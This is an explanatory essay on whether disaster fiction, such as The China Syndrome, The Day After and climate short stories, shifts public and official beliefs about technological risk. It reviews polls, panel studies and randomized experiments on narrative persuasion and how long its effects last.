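# Does fiction about catastrophe change what the public and policymakers believe about technological risk?

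## How a story might change a belief about risk, and how to tell

Catastrophe fiction is any invented story in which a technology or a human-made hazard causes mass harm, for example through nuclear war, a ruined climate, an engineered disease or a machine that escapes its makers' control. These novels, films and television dramas reach millions of people who will never read a safety assessment, and people have long argued over whether the stories change what the public believes and what governments do.

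Film-makers and activists tend to be sure that stories change beliefs about risk. In *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about a near-meltdown at a nuclear power plant, Jane Fonda played a television reporter who witnesses the emergency. She later recalled with satisfaction that the film had helped turn two men against nuclear power, one of them her future husband Ted Turner. Dubner and Levitt retold the story more critically in a 2007 newspaper column, *Jane Fonda's role in global warming*. They asked whether Fonda was among the worst villains of global warming, reasoning that a country scared away from nuclear power keeps burning coal. The nuclear industry, which had attacked the film as fear-mongering, also took its influence for granted. *Classic Revisited*, a look back at the film by the pacifist War Resisters League, was more doubtful and called it "hardly the main inspiration" for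 the protests of 1979.

For a long time nobody had much evidence on this question. When the US National Science Foundation (2004) funded surveys about a climate disaster film, the researchers wrote in their summary that no one had yet studied empirically how films affect public perceptions of risk, and that the case for an effect rested on anecdotes about films like *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*. They overlooked at least one study of a television film, by Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), but their description was otherwise fair.

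### Five outcomes, often run together

People disagree partly because they measure different things. Risk perception is what a person believes and feels about a hazard. It includes perceived likelihood, which is how probable the person thinks the harm is, and concern, which is how worried they say they are. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and how high they rank it among others. Policy support is agreement with a specific government action. Elite attention is the time, questions, hearings or orders that officials devote to the issue.

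Suppose a viewer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a virus will escape from a laboratory in the next decade. She then sees a film in which a virus escapes only because a villain bribes a guard, floods a basement and disables the alarms. She leaves thinking that a real escape would require a lot to go wrong, and lowers her estimate to one in twenty. But she also sleeps badly, and her worry rises from three to five on a seven-point scale. She now counts laboratory accidents among the country's main problems for the first time. Because the film's inspectors are incompetent, she is less willing to pay for more inspectors. Meanwhile, a senator who has not seen the film reads about the queues at cinemas and calls a hearing. A pollster could conclude that the film frightened this viewer or reassured her, depending on the question.

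People can fear a technology without expecting it to kill many people. Firebaugh's 1980 research memorandum, *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, described a study in which members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. They put nuclear power first, above cars and handguns. Yet when researchers asked other League members how many Americans each activity would kill in an average year, they guessed 28,000 for motor vehicles and 20 for nuclear power. A film could therefore make people more afraid of nuclear power without changing how many deaths they expect from it.

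Salience can also change without a change in belief. Older research on news had found that media changed which issues people thought about without changing their opinions. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) therefore coded the priority people give an issue separately from their attitudes and beliefs in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, a pooled analysis of 77 experimental comparisons. Schofield and Pavelchak saw something similar with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The salience of nuclear war rose, although polls on government policy had suggested that the film had little effect.

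### From story to belief

Psychologists' main explanation starts with transportation, a state of absorption in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the events of a story. Green and Brock (2000) set out the steps in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. An absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with facts that contradict the story. Disbelieving also takes effort, since people tend to accept what they read and correct it afterwards, and an absorbed reader has little wish to object. The reader therefore does less of what researchers call counter-arguing. Meanwhile, the events feel a little like personal experience, and affection for the characters gives weight to what they believe.

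Green and Brock tested this with short stories, including a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers held more of the beliefs that the story implied and found fewer "false notes" in it. That alone is weak evidence that absorption changes beliefs, since people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. In the last of four experiments, with 258 participants, Green and Brock lowered absorption by telling some readers to look out for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Those readers came away with weaker story-consistent beliefs, which is much better evidence that absorption helps change beliefs.

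People mostly take general beliefs from stories. In their review of this research, *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) note that viewers of a political drama may form views on the issues but will hardly believe that the fictional president holds office. By the same logic, the audience of a reactor thriller might come to believe that power companies hide faults, but form no belief about a particular plant in California.

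Vivid images may have a separate effect. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A film gives viewers a detailed picture of a disaster that may never have happened. When they are later asked about the danger, they recall the picture easily and so judge the disaster probable. If this is right, fiction should matter most when people have no images of a real disaster to recall. This account is plausible but has little support because, as Green and Appel point out, few studies of persuasion by stories have tested imagery directly.

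A film can also affect people who never see it. Reviewers, news programmes and campaigners use its release to talk about the hazard, and theorists of the social amplification of risk study how such talk enlarges or shrinks the public's reaction. The film's opponents contribute too. In an essay on *The China Syndrome* for the film journal *Jump Cut*, the critic Weimberg (1981) reported that a pro-nuclear trade organisation sent press kits to virtually every reviewer in the United States to explain how impossible the plot was. Such talk could make a hazard more salient across a whole country while hardly changing the beliefs of those who saw the film.

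Some viewers have the opposite reaction and dismiss the danger as "only a film". The nuclear industry encouraged this. About a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Carolina Power and Light Company told readers of its newsletter, which The Sun's *Truth Is Stranger* reprinted, that the film "requires a suspension of disbelief by the audience" to provide its thrills. Weimberg thought viewers only partly discount the danger, because after leaving the cinema they remember having been afraid as well as knowing that the story was invented.

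Experiments tend to support Weimberg. Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or to the beliefs that went with absorption. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) applied the labels to a speech and found that readers examined the "factual" version more critically, but that the two versions were about equally persuasive. A fiction label is therefore weak protection against persuasion, though implausibility may be stronger. Green and Appel describe a study in which modern technology in a story set in the past made the story less realistic and readers less engaged. An implausible film may well leave its audience thinking the danger is as silly as the plot.

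### What each study design can prove

A randomized experiment assigns people by chance to see the story or not. This spreads earlier beliefs, politics and taste in films evenly over both groups, so if the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the story caused the difference. No other design gives such strong evidence of cause. But the setting is artificial, because volunteers watch at a researcher's request, usually without the news coverage and discussion that surround a story in ordinary life. Rahmani and colleagues found a sizable average effect on attitudes and beliefs, around three-tenths of the normal spread of answers, but effects were larger in laboratories and online than in the field.

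Most experimenters question people straight after the story, but its effect on their beliefs could weaken or grow over the following month. Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain why in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. Newer messages may weaken the effect, and it may also fade in viewers who were too absorbed to weigh the arguments. But viewers who keep thinking about the story may end up more persuaded than they were at first. Researchers can tell only by asking people again days, weeks or months later.

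A panel study questions the same people two or more times in the course of their ordinary lives. If it includes a control group who did not watch the film, researchers can compare how much viewers and non-viewers changed, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups. But viewers' beliefs may already have been moving in the film's direction, and non-viewers have read the same newspapers, so the comparison does not capture any effect the film had on both groups through the news. A panel without a control group is much weaker, because researchers can't separate the film's effect from that of anything else that happened between the interviews.

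Comparing viewers with non-viewers only once, after a film's release, gives the weakest evidence that it changed beliefs, because the two groups may have differed before anyone chose to watch (a selection effect). Suppose 30 of a town's 100 adults think a reactor accident is likely, and a film about one changes nobody's mind. Half of those 30 see the film, as do 14 of the other 70. A poll afterwards will find that 15 of the 29 viewers (52 percent) think an accident is likely, compared with 15 of the 71 non-viewers (21 percent), a 31-point gap that comes entirely from who chose to watch.

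Selection can also occur among people who watch the same film, because their existing beliefs and experiences affect how absorbed they become. Green and Appel report that people who believe in their own luck became more absorbed in an advertisement about a lottery win, and that readers with gay friends or relatives became more absorbed in a story in which homosexuality was prominent. So if a survey shows that the most absorbed viewers are also the most worried, they may simply have been worried before they saw the film.

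### The China Syndrome and Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome* opened in the United States on 16 March 1979. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and about 144,000 people living within 15 miles left their homes. By coincidence, the film includes a line about a meltdown ruining "an area the size of Pennsylvania". Michael Douglas, who produced and acted in the film, told Dubner and Levitt that television news had alternated between live pictures of the plant and scenes from the film, and that he turned against nuclear power then and there.

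Comparing a poll from 1978 with one from April 1979 could make the film seem responsible for a change that the accident at Three Mile Island may have caused. The pollster Harris regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a 1980 article in the magazine Resources that reviewed more than forty polls, reports that supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. But Harris's last poll before the accident was in autumn 1978, before the film came out, so the series can't isolate the film's effect during the twelve days it was in cinemas before the accident.

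The later ups and downs track news of the accident. Support recovered as the story left the front pages, and the lead was back to 19 points in August. It dipped again in late October, when the presidential commission on the accident reported, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. The slide had already begun before March 1979. In October 1978, Harris found that Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 percent to 35. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) reviewed about 230 surveys in *Nuclear Power and the Public* and traced that local opposition back to the early 1970s. They judged that support for building plants in general held steady until the accident, but according to the article in *Resources* it began slipping some months earlier.

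Harris's question about safety puts a rough upper limit on how much the film can have changed beliefs about the safety of nuclear plants. In October 1978, 28 percent of Americans called the plants "not so safe" or dangerous. In the week after the accident, when the film had been out for three weeks, 30 percent did. The share answering "very safe" fell from 26 to 21 percent, but "somewhat safe" rose by eight points. After both the film and the accident, this belief had scarcely changed, while support for new plants had dropped sharply. The film's effect could have been larger if something else was making people see the plants as safer. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a history drawn from the Roper Center's polling archive, reports that in 1979 Americans named fuel shortages as the country's worst problem after inflation and the cost of living, which is a reason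 to want reactors.

Alarm about nuclear power may also have led people to see *The China Syndrome*. A film's takings usually drop in its third weekend, but this film's did not, according to MTV's *Eric's Time Capsule*. The accident at Three Mile Island had presumably sent people to the cinema. A survey of viewers that spring would have included many people who were alarmed by the accident before they saw the film.

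Weimberg made the most ambitious case for the influence of *The China Syndrome*, which came out twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident, by imagining other sequences of events. Had the film come out after the accident, audiences would have taken it for a commercial retelling. Without the accident, it would have passed as an unusual thriller. Without the film, the accident would have been one more distant news item that informed people but gave them no motive to protest. On this view, only the actual sequence could politicise the country. The argument is ingenious, but Weimberg had no audience data, and the three alternatives can't be observed. Later events count somewhat against it. No Hollywood thriller about a nuclear accident came out just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, yet afterwards a majority of Americans (62 percent) opposed new nuclear plants for the first time,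 though Chernobyl was a far worse accident.

The film may still have shaped how Americans pictured the accident at Three Mile Island. *Rotten to the Core* (Shaw, 2013), a historian's case study, examines the film's part in supplying the images and plot through which the public understood the accident. Douglas's memory of the television coverage is consistent with that. But the polls cannot show that Americans' opinion of nuclear power would have been any different without the film.

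### Four checks for claims about officials

Surveys and experiments are little help in judging whether a story influenced a president or a minister, because only one person holds the office at a time and researchers can't randomly assign officials to watch a film. The evidence has to come from the documentary record, and a claim that a story influenced an official should pass four checks.

- **Documented exposure.** A diary entry, a screening log or a letter shows that this official saw or read the story. That everyone in the capital was talking about it will not do.
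- **A recorded reaction.** The official wrote or said something about it, preferably at the time. Recollections decades later count for less, above all when they come from people with a film to promote.
- **A later decision that fits.** An order, a bill or a hearing followed, and it dealt with the hazard in the story. An official can be shaken by a film and change nothing.
- **Rival causes examined.** Someone has asked whether the decision was already in draft, and whether an accident, an election or a budget explains the timing as well or better.

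A claim that passes all four is credible as a claim that the story contributed. The checks cannot say how much it contributed.

The evidence here gives little support to the popular notion that *The China Syndrome* stopped America from building reactors. The converts Fonda named were her father-in-law and Ted Turner, neither of whom licensed power plants. Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, summarises an article he wrote with Nathan Hultman, in which they count 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 as earlier than the accident. The film opened only twelve days before the accident, so almost all of those cancellations also came before the film. Reactors were already struggling to compete on cost. At most, the film contributed to the other 60 percent, and the accident, Chernobyl and construction costs are all more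 plausible causes.

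## What randomized experiments show about size and duration

*The China Syndrome* opened so soon before the Three Mile Island accident that polls cannot separate their effects. Randomized experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who sees a story. Dozens of these experiments, few of them with stories about catastrophe, give a fair idea of how much a story influences its viewers. The evidence conflicts on how long that influence lasts.

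### The size of the average effect

Rahmani and colleagues pooled 77 comparisons from 57 articles, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of the comparisons, researchers gave one group a film, a television episode or a radio drama, and the other nothing or an unrelated programme. Because the questionnaires used different scales, they divided each difference between the groups by the control group's standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers normally spread. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

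The table shows these averages. The interval is the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well. The figures in the last column are calculated assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95 percent interval | New place of the middle person among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 61st |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 | 62nd |
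| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 62nd |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 | 58th |
| Priorities | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 | 56th |
| Sense of what others do or approve of | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 | 52nd |

An effect of 0.3 would move the middle person in a group of 100 to roughly 62nd place, if the group were ranked from least to most convinced of the story's message and the other members had not seen the story. If half the public agreed with the message beforehand, about 62 percent would agree afterwards, and if 10 percent agreed beforehand, about 16 percent would. That is a lot for a single story, but most people would still give the same answer as before.

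The estimate for priorities is among the weakest, although it matters most for the common claim that a film "put the issue on the map". Only four studies measured how important people thought the issue was. Their average effect is positive, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a moderate negative one. Rahmani and colleagues calculated that so few studies could not reliably detect even a sizable effect.

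One of their coding rules probably raises the averages somewhat. When it was unclear which way a story should move people, they recorded the size of the change without its sign, so a shift in either direction counted as persuasion. However, they found no tendency for small studies to report larger effects, which is the usual sign that journals prefer positive results.

Stories moved people by 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.28 online, but by only 0.11 in field experiments, where conditions were closer to ordinary life. An effect of 0.11 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and its interval includes zero. Some of the gap may arise because researchers in some field experiments could only invite people to listen, so the average may include people who stayed away. Attention probably matters too. Rahmani and colleagues point to earlier work in which the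 same message had stronger effects in a laboratory-like setting than in the field. A cinema audience is attentive, like people in a laboratory, but then goes home to other news and worries. The effect of a film on general release is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations for those who see it, and will be far smaller across a whole country, because most people won't see it.

It is also unclear whether the story itself adds to the persuasive effect. In 14 comparisons, researchers gave the second group the same information without a story, for example as an interview with a doctor. Stories had a larger effect by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true advantage could be zero. For beliefs alone, the difference was 0.01, so a plain explanation of a danger may well change beliefs about as much as a drama does.

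Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories instead have the advantage of attracting people who would never sit through the explanation. This is plausible, since participants in several of the experiments enjoyed the story more than the plain version, but it is untested, because none of the experiments that compared the two let people choose whether to watch. The idea is appealing for catastrophe fiction because few people read reactor safety reports in their free time. But a large audience changes opinion only if it includes people who did not already agree.

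### How little of this concerns disaster

Most of the stories in the pooled analysis have little in common with a disaster film. Of the 63 main comparisons, 28 measured outcomes related to health and 22 measured stigma against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Rahmani and colleagues list studies of stories such as a soap opera about HIV risk, a bilingual drama for kidney patients and an episode of a police series about assisted suicide. They searched with terms such as "edutainment" and "narrative persuasion", which would tend to find stories made or studied as tools of persuasion. They left out printed fiction, and their search ended in 2020, before most of the experiments on stories about AI.

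These omissions matter because a health drama asks its viewers to do something they can do, such as book a cancer test, while a film about nuclear war leaves them afraid of something only governments can prevent. The average effect may still apply to such films to some extent. Stories designed to educate had almost the same effect (0.23) as stories made chiefly to entertain (0.24), and the effects on subjects other than health and prejudice were also positive. But the educational stories were mostly about health and the entertaining ones mostly about prejudice, so the comparison is loose.

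An older analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016) provides some support. They pooled 34 studies with 7,376 participants, again comparing people who received a story with people who did not, and reached the same conclusion, that stories shift beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This agreement makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of one team's choices, but it does not make the finding more relevant to disasters.

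In 2018, Bekalu and colleagues showed 627 people online either clips from *Contagion*, a film about a deadly pandemic, or a plain message about influenza. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the clips informed and persuaded viewers less than the plain message did. This gives little reason to hope that thrillers can teach the public about pandemics, though it is one experiment, and clips give viewers little chance to become absorbed in the story.

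Jones and Paris (2018) studied a political effect of dark fiction in three experiments, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. They used *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel state makes children fight to the death on television, and *Divergent*, in which young heroes also resist an oppressive order. In the first experiment, 272 American adults watched material from one of these films or watched nothing. The second, with 408 undergraduates, added a group who watched *The Fast and the Furious*, from a series of car-chase films, to check whether any exciting, violent film would have the same effect. In the third, some of the 293 undergraduates watched news footage of real political conflict in Thailand, so that Jones and Paris could compare fictional unrest with real unrest.

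Dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. It did not lower their trust in government, which might seem the likelier effect of a story about a murderous state. This fits Rahmani and colleagues' remark that stories rarely change people's broad values and instead change their attitudes to the particular things depicted. The heroes of these films rebel, and viewers became more accepting of rebellion. If catastrophe fiction works the same way, a film about a laboratory leak might change what viewers think of a scientist who breaks the rules to save everyone, but not what they think of laboratory regulation.

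### Two climate stories and a control

The experiment closest to catastrophe fiction used print. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, reported the first experimental test of climate fiction's effects on readers, both immediately and after a delay. They recruited more than 2,000 people across the United States, according to *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (Weber, 2024), a profile of the lead author by his college. The environmental news site Grist adds that these people were interested in reading fiction and moderately concerned about climate change. They belonged to the "Concerned" and "Cautious" groups, two of the six into which Yale researchers sort Americans by their views on global warming. The experiment therefore did not test how climate fiction affects people who dismiss the problem or are already alarmed by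 it.

Each participant read one of three short stories online. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" takes place in a future American Southwest that drought has ruined. In Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk about global warming on an aeroplane while another passenger has a heart attack. The control group read a story by David Foster Wallace that had no environmental theme.

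Afterwards, the researchers asked about several of the outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*, from Empirical Ecocriticism, reports that readers of either climate story believed more strongly that warming will bring more natural disasters and poverty, which is a measure of perceived likelihood. They also became more worried, thought the issue more important, and expected more harm to themselves and to future generations. *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, by the study's lead author, Schneider-Mayerson, adds that readers expected more droughts and refugees, and describes the effects as "small to medium". Psychologists usually call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so these gains were broadly in line with the pooled average.

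The two stories had similar effects, which surprised the lead author. This result also fits poorly with the theory that fiction persuades through vivid images of disaster. If it did so mainly this way, the story set in a parched and violent Southwest should have moved readers more than the one about an argument on an aeroplane. Both stories may have worked by absorbing readers and making them sympathize with the characters, which the researchers found accounted for many of the effects. Or they may simply have reminded readers of a subject they were already uneasy about. Some participants may also have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for, because they read a story about the climate and then answered a questionnaire about it.

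The researchers questioned the same people again a month later and found that the effects were no longer statistically significant, though they may not have fallen to zero. If, for example, 350 people in each group answered the second questionnaire, chance alone would often produce gaps of up to 0.15 standard deviations between two groups, so a real effect of 0.1 would usually go undetected. Because the effects were modest at first, they could have shrunk by half and become undetectable. The result does rule out a large effect lasting a month.

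Schneider-Mayerson regards the experiment's result as a lower limit on fiction's effect. He told Grist that nobody should expect a 20-page story to change a life, and argues that people who read whole novels, and meet the same theme in journalism, television and film, should change more and for longer. The point about length is reasonable, but his earlier survey of 161 readers of 19 climate novels partly undercuts his optimism. Those readers tended to be younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than non-readers. A novel may affect a given reader more than a short story would, but the people who choose to read climate novels are often those whose views can change least. For the experiment, the researchers selected people who were neither convinced nor hostile.

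His survey of readers of *The Water Knife*, Bacigalupi's violent thriller about states that fight over water and close their borders to migrants, suggests that readers can also take the wrong lesson from a story. The novel drew more moderates and conservatives than most climate fiction, and many readers came to sympathise with its migrants, as the author had intended. Others mostly felt grateful for their own comfort. A cashier from Pennsylvania who described himself as very liberal wrote about what people without water might do to him to get it, and added, "That thought frightens me." A survey of readers cannot prove that the book caused this fear, but a questionnaire that measured only concern would make his response look like a success for the novel.

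Other experimenters have also found that a text can move readers without detectably increasing their support for a policy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an imaginary person in the future, or an AI-written letter from their own future child. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for future generations than the report did, but neither detectably raised their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. The report may itself have persuaded people, so the letters could still have raised policy support compared with reading nothing.

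### How long the effects last

The climate stories' effects faded, which seems to conflict with the pooled analysis. Rahmani and colleagues compared answers collected straight after a story with answers collected one week to two years later. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations at first and 0.20 after the delay. The difference was not statistically significant, and Rahmani and colleagues concluded that effects can persist for months or even years.

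The delayed effect was clearly above zero, so the conclusion holds in the sense that some of the effect lasted. The evidence that little was lost is weaker, because both averages are imprecise enough that the data would also fit a loss of more than half. Studies that measured people both immediately and later are a better test, and almost all of them found that the effect declined.

Oschatz and Marker focused on studies of that better kind and found 14 experiments in which people received a single story or a single non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and answered questions both immediately and later. The delays averaged two months and ran up to six. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, and the change between the two is well within the range of chance.

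These figures measure the gap between the effects of two messages, so they don't show how much of a story's effect lasts. Suppose a story about cancer screening first moves people by 0.50 and a brochure moves them by 0.36. If those effects drop to 0.20 and 0.04 after two months, the gap grows from 0.14 to 0.16 even though the story has lost more than half its effect. In the studies themselves, some of the stories' effect must have remained, unless the brochures had begun to push people in the opposite direction.

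Several details of the same analysis make it less promising for catastrophe fiction. Twelve of the 14 experiments were about health. Stories had a detectable advantage on attitudes, intentions and, later, behaviour, but not on beliefs at either time. In the seven experiments that used fiction, the later advantage was 0.08, and its interval just touched zero. Absorption in the story explained a small part of its immediate advantage and no detectable part of the later one. There were too few studies to settle the matter, but if the persuasive effect of absorption fades, how absorbed an audience is during a film is a poor guide to what it will believe months later.

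In one experiment, by contrast, the effect of a story appeared to grow over time. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reports on 81 people, mostly women and on average 27 years old, who read either a control story or a story about a student who believes that a radical group has kidnapped him. The characters in the kidnapping story make 16 claims about the real world, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half the participants rated statements about these claims on a nine-point scale immediately, and the other half did so two weeks later. Compared with the control group, agreement with the truth among those who had read the false claims was 0.34 points lower immediately and 0.61 points lower after two weeks.

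Appel and Richter call this a sleeper effect, a term from wartime research on persuasion. Readers know that a story is invented, so at first they discount its claims. Over time they forget where they picked up a claim but remember the claim itself. If the effect applied to disaster films, a viewer might at first dismiss a film's absurd science but half believe it a month later.

The evidence that the effect grew is thin, however. About 29 people read the kidnapping story in each half of the experiment, and each of the two averages has a standard error of 0.13 points, so the growth from 0.34 to 0.61 could easily be chance. Appel and Richter's statistically significant result was for the widening gap between true and false claims, and part of that gap came from readers agreeing slightly more with the true ones. Each person answered the questions only once. Almost everyone who has measured effects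 at two times has seen them shrink.

### Why both findings can be right

Effects last in the pooled results but fade in the climate story experiments, and part of this conflict comes from which studies measured people again later. More than half of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues collected, including all the online experiments, measured people only once, right after the story. Suppose that ten online experiments with short clips find an immediate effect of 0.27, which would be zero after a month, but nobody checks. Ten other experiments, with long radio serials, find an effect of 0.20 a month after the last episode. An analyst who averages the immediate and later results separately will get 0.27 and 0.20 and conclude that effects mostly last, even though the clips' effect has disappeared.

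The length of exposure also varies widely. In a field experiment in Rwanda, listeners heard four 20-minute episodes of a radio drama about ethnic reconciliation every month for a year, 16 hours in total. Parents in Uganda listened to a podcast about how to judge health claims over seven to ten weeks. Studies with long follow-ups often test long interventions, and a year of episodes would be expected to have a more lasting effect than a single short story. Repetition can't fully explain the lasting effects, though, because Oschatz and Marker included only single exposures and still found that the advantage of stories lasted for months.

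How long an effect lasts probably also depends on what the researchers measure. If a drama persuades a woman to have a cancer test, no later message can undo that. Worry about climate change can fade as the rent and the news take up people's attention. The control group also keeps hearing about the climate after the experiment, so the difference between the groups shrinks even if nobody forgets the story. By contrast, few of Appel and Richter's readers would have heard much about the study's 16 facts in the following two weeks, and nothing corrected what they had read. If so, the effects of fiction should last longer for dangers that people seldom hear about elsewhere than for those they argue about every week.

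*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,014 people either to watch an episode about climate change from *Madam Secretary*, a series about an American secretary of state, or to a comparison group. The researchers surveyed everyone before the episode, right after it, three to five days later and seven to ten days later. Watching the episode strengthened what they call pro-climate beliefs and attitudes. These gains tended to shrink with each survey, but many remained in the last one. The short stories had no detectable effect after a month. The two experiments differ in medium, sample and questions, so their results can't be plotted as a single curve, but both are consistent with an effect that weakens over weeks.

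These climate experiments are a better guide than the pooled average to the effect of seeing one film about one disaster, because they are closer in subject and followed the same people over time. They suggest a modest shift that is detectable for a week or more but hard to find after a month. A film that stays in the news and in conversation for weeks might do more, because people would be reminded of it repeatedly. None of these experiments gave people months of catastrophe fiction, so the idea that repetition would make its effects last is still based mainly on dramas about health and reconciliation.

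## The Day After (1983) and nuclear war

On Sunday 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film that people argued about for weeks. That gave it a better chance of a lasting effect than a short story read once online. It follows a surgeon, a farming family planning a wedding and some airmen from a missile base, in and around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City, while the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin. Then American missiles launch from the surrounding fields and Soviet missiles strike. The rest of the film shows the survivors losing their hair, their homes and the people close to them, and never reveals which side launched first.

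In *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, a history of the film's making and reception, Overpeck (2012) traces the idea for *The Day After* to Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive who was influenced by seeing the thriller *The China Syndrome*. About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, including more than half of American adults. No television film had drawn a larger audience.

### The predictions

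Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Activists campaigning for a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop building nuclear weapons, passed round pirated copies, wrote viewing guides and organised viewing parties. One boasted to a reporter that the network was in effect giving their cause $7 million of free publicity. Conservatives dreaded the film's influence, and William Rusher, the publisher of the magazine National Review, foresaw "ignorant public hysteria".

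White House officials were worried too. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, had just seen the film when he sent a memo to the presidential adviser Edwin Meese on 3 November. He thought the film could have "a significant effect on public opinion", and more impact than *The China Syndrome*. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022), a digitised folder of papers from Meese's office.

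The Day After did not cause the panic that some had expected. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, had cleared their schedules for the day after the broadcast, and hotlines were ready for distraught viewers. According to Overpeck, the hotlines received few calls. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and most callers supported the film.

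### What the surveys found

Several teams of researchers had seen the broadcast coming and prepared surveys, which is rare for a film. Their results look contradictory.

The survey that found the least change was a national one, reported in *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams et al., 1984). It was conducted by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, and neither did opposition to unilateral disarmament or beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. These results held after controlling for age, education, sex and party. The one significant change favoured President Ronald Reagan, whom the film's admirers had hoped it would embarrass. When asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democrat running to replace him, 58 percent of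 respondents refused to name either man after the film, up from 47 percent before it.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) called the change a "rally-round-the-flag" effect in *Before and after the day after*, the journal version of this work. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new crusade against nuclear weapons.

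Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast, questioned the same people again afterwards, and found substantial changes. People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war than they had before, and fewer of them wanted to survive one. They felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say that they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes appeared in viewers and non-viewers alike, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the controversy around the film.

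Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, surveyed 370 university students eight days before the film was broadcast and again ten days after. They did not tell the students what the study was for, and asked only at the end who had seen the film. Students who had seen it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, while the others did not. Attitudes to arms control did not change significantly in either group.

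*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert et al., 1985), another student study, had the strangest result. The researchers expected the film to backfire because it frightened viewers without offering them a way to remove the threat. They tested 63 undergraduates before and after they saw it, and also gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, but the non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the publicity had made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but in milder terms than people who had watched Kansas City burn. That may be so, but they admitted that most other studies of the film had not found this pattern, and 63 viewers are too few to count for much against those studies.

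### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when each team began interviewing. By the evening of 20 November, Americans had been through weeks of magazine covers, sermons, school warnings and arguments about the film. Adams's team did its "before" interviews that night, so any effect of this publicity on opinion was already present in them.

Suppose 40 percent of adults were seriously worried about nuclear war in October, the publicity raised this to 50 percent by the evening of the broadcast, and the film itself added 3 points among viewers. A team that telephoned people only that evening would find a rise from 50 to 53 percent, which chance could easily produce in samples of about 500. A team that had started two weeks earlier, when the figure was 42 percent, would find a rise of 8 points among non-viewers and 11 among viewers, and would report that the film and its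 controversy had affected viewers and non-viewers alike. Both results would be accurate, because the first team started after the publicity had already raised concern.

A panel study published in 1985 by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman supports this reading. They found that news coverage and conversation about the film had more effect than watching it, and that the salience of nuclear war and people's information about it changed more than their attitudes did.

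However, changes that appear in both viewers and non-viewers may have nothing to do with a film. The United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe the same month *The Day After* aired, and that news was also frightening. Schofield and Pavelchak had no group of Americans who had missed both the film's publicity and the other news, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

The telephone survey compared 510 interviews with 418, so on a question that divides people evenly, a change of less than about six points could be chance. The experiments on other stories suggest that a film on general release shifts its viewers' answers by between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, or 4 to 12 points on such a question. The survey could therefore have missed an effect at the lower end of that range, though it probably would have detected one at the upper end.

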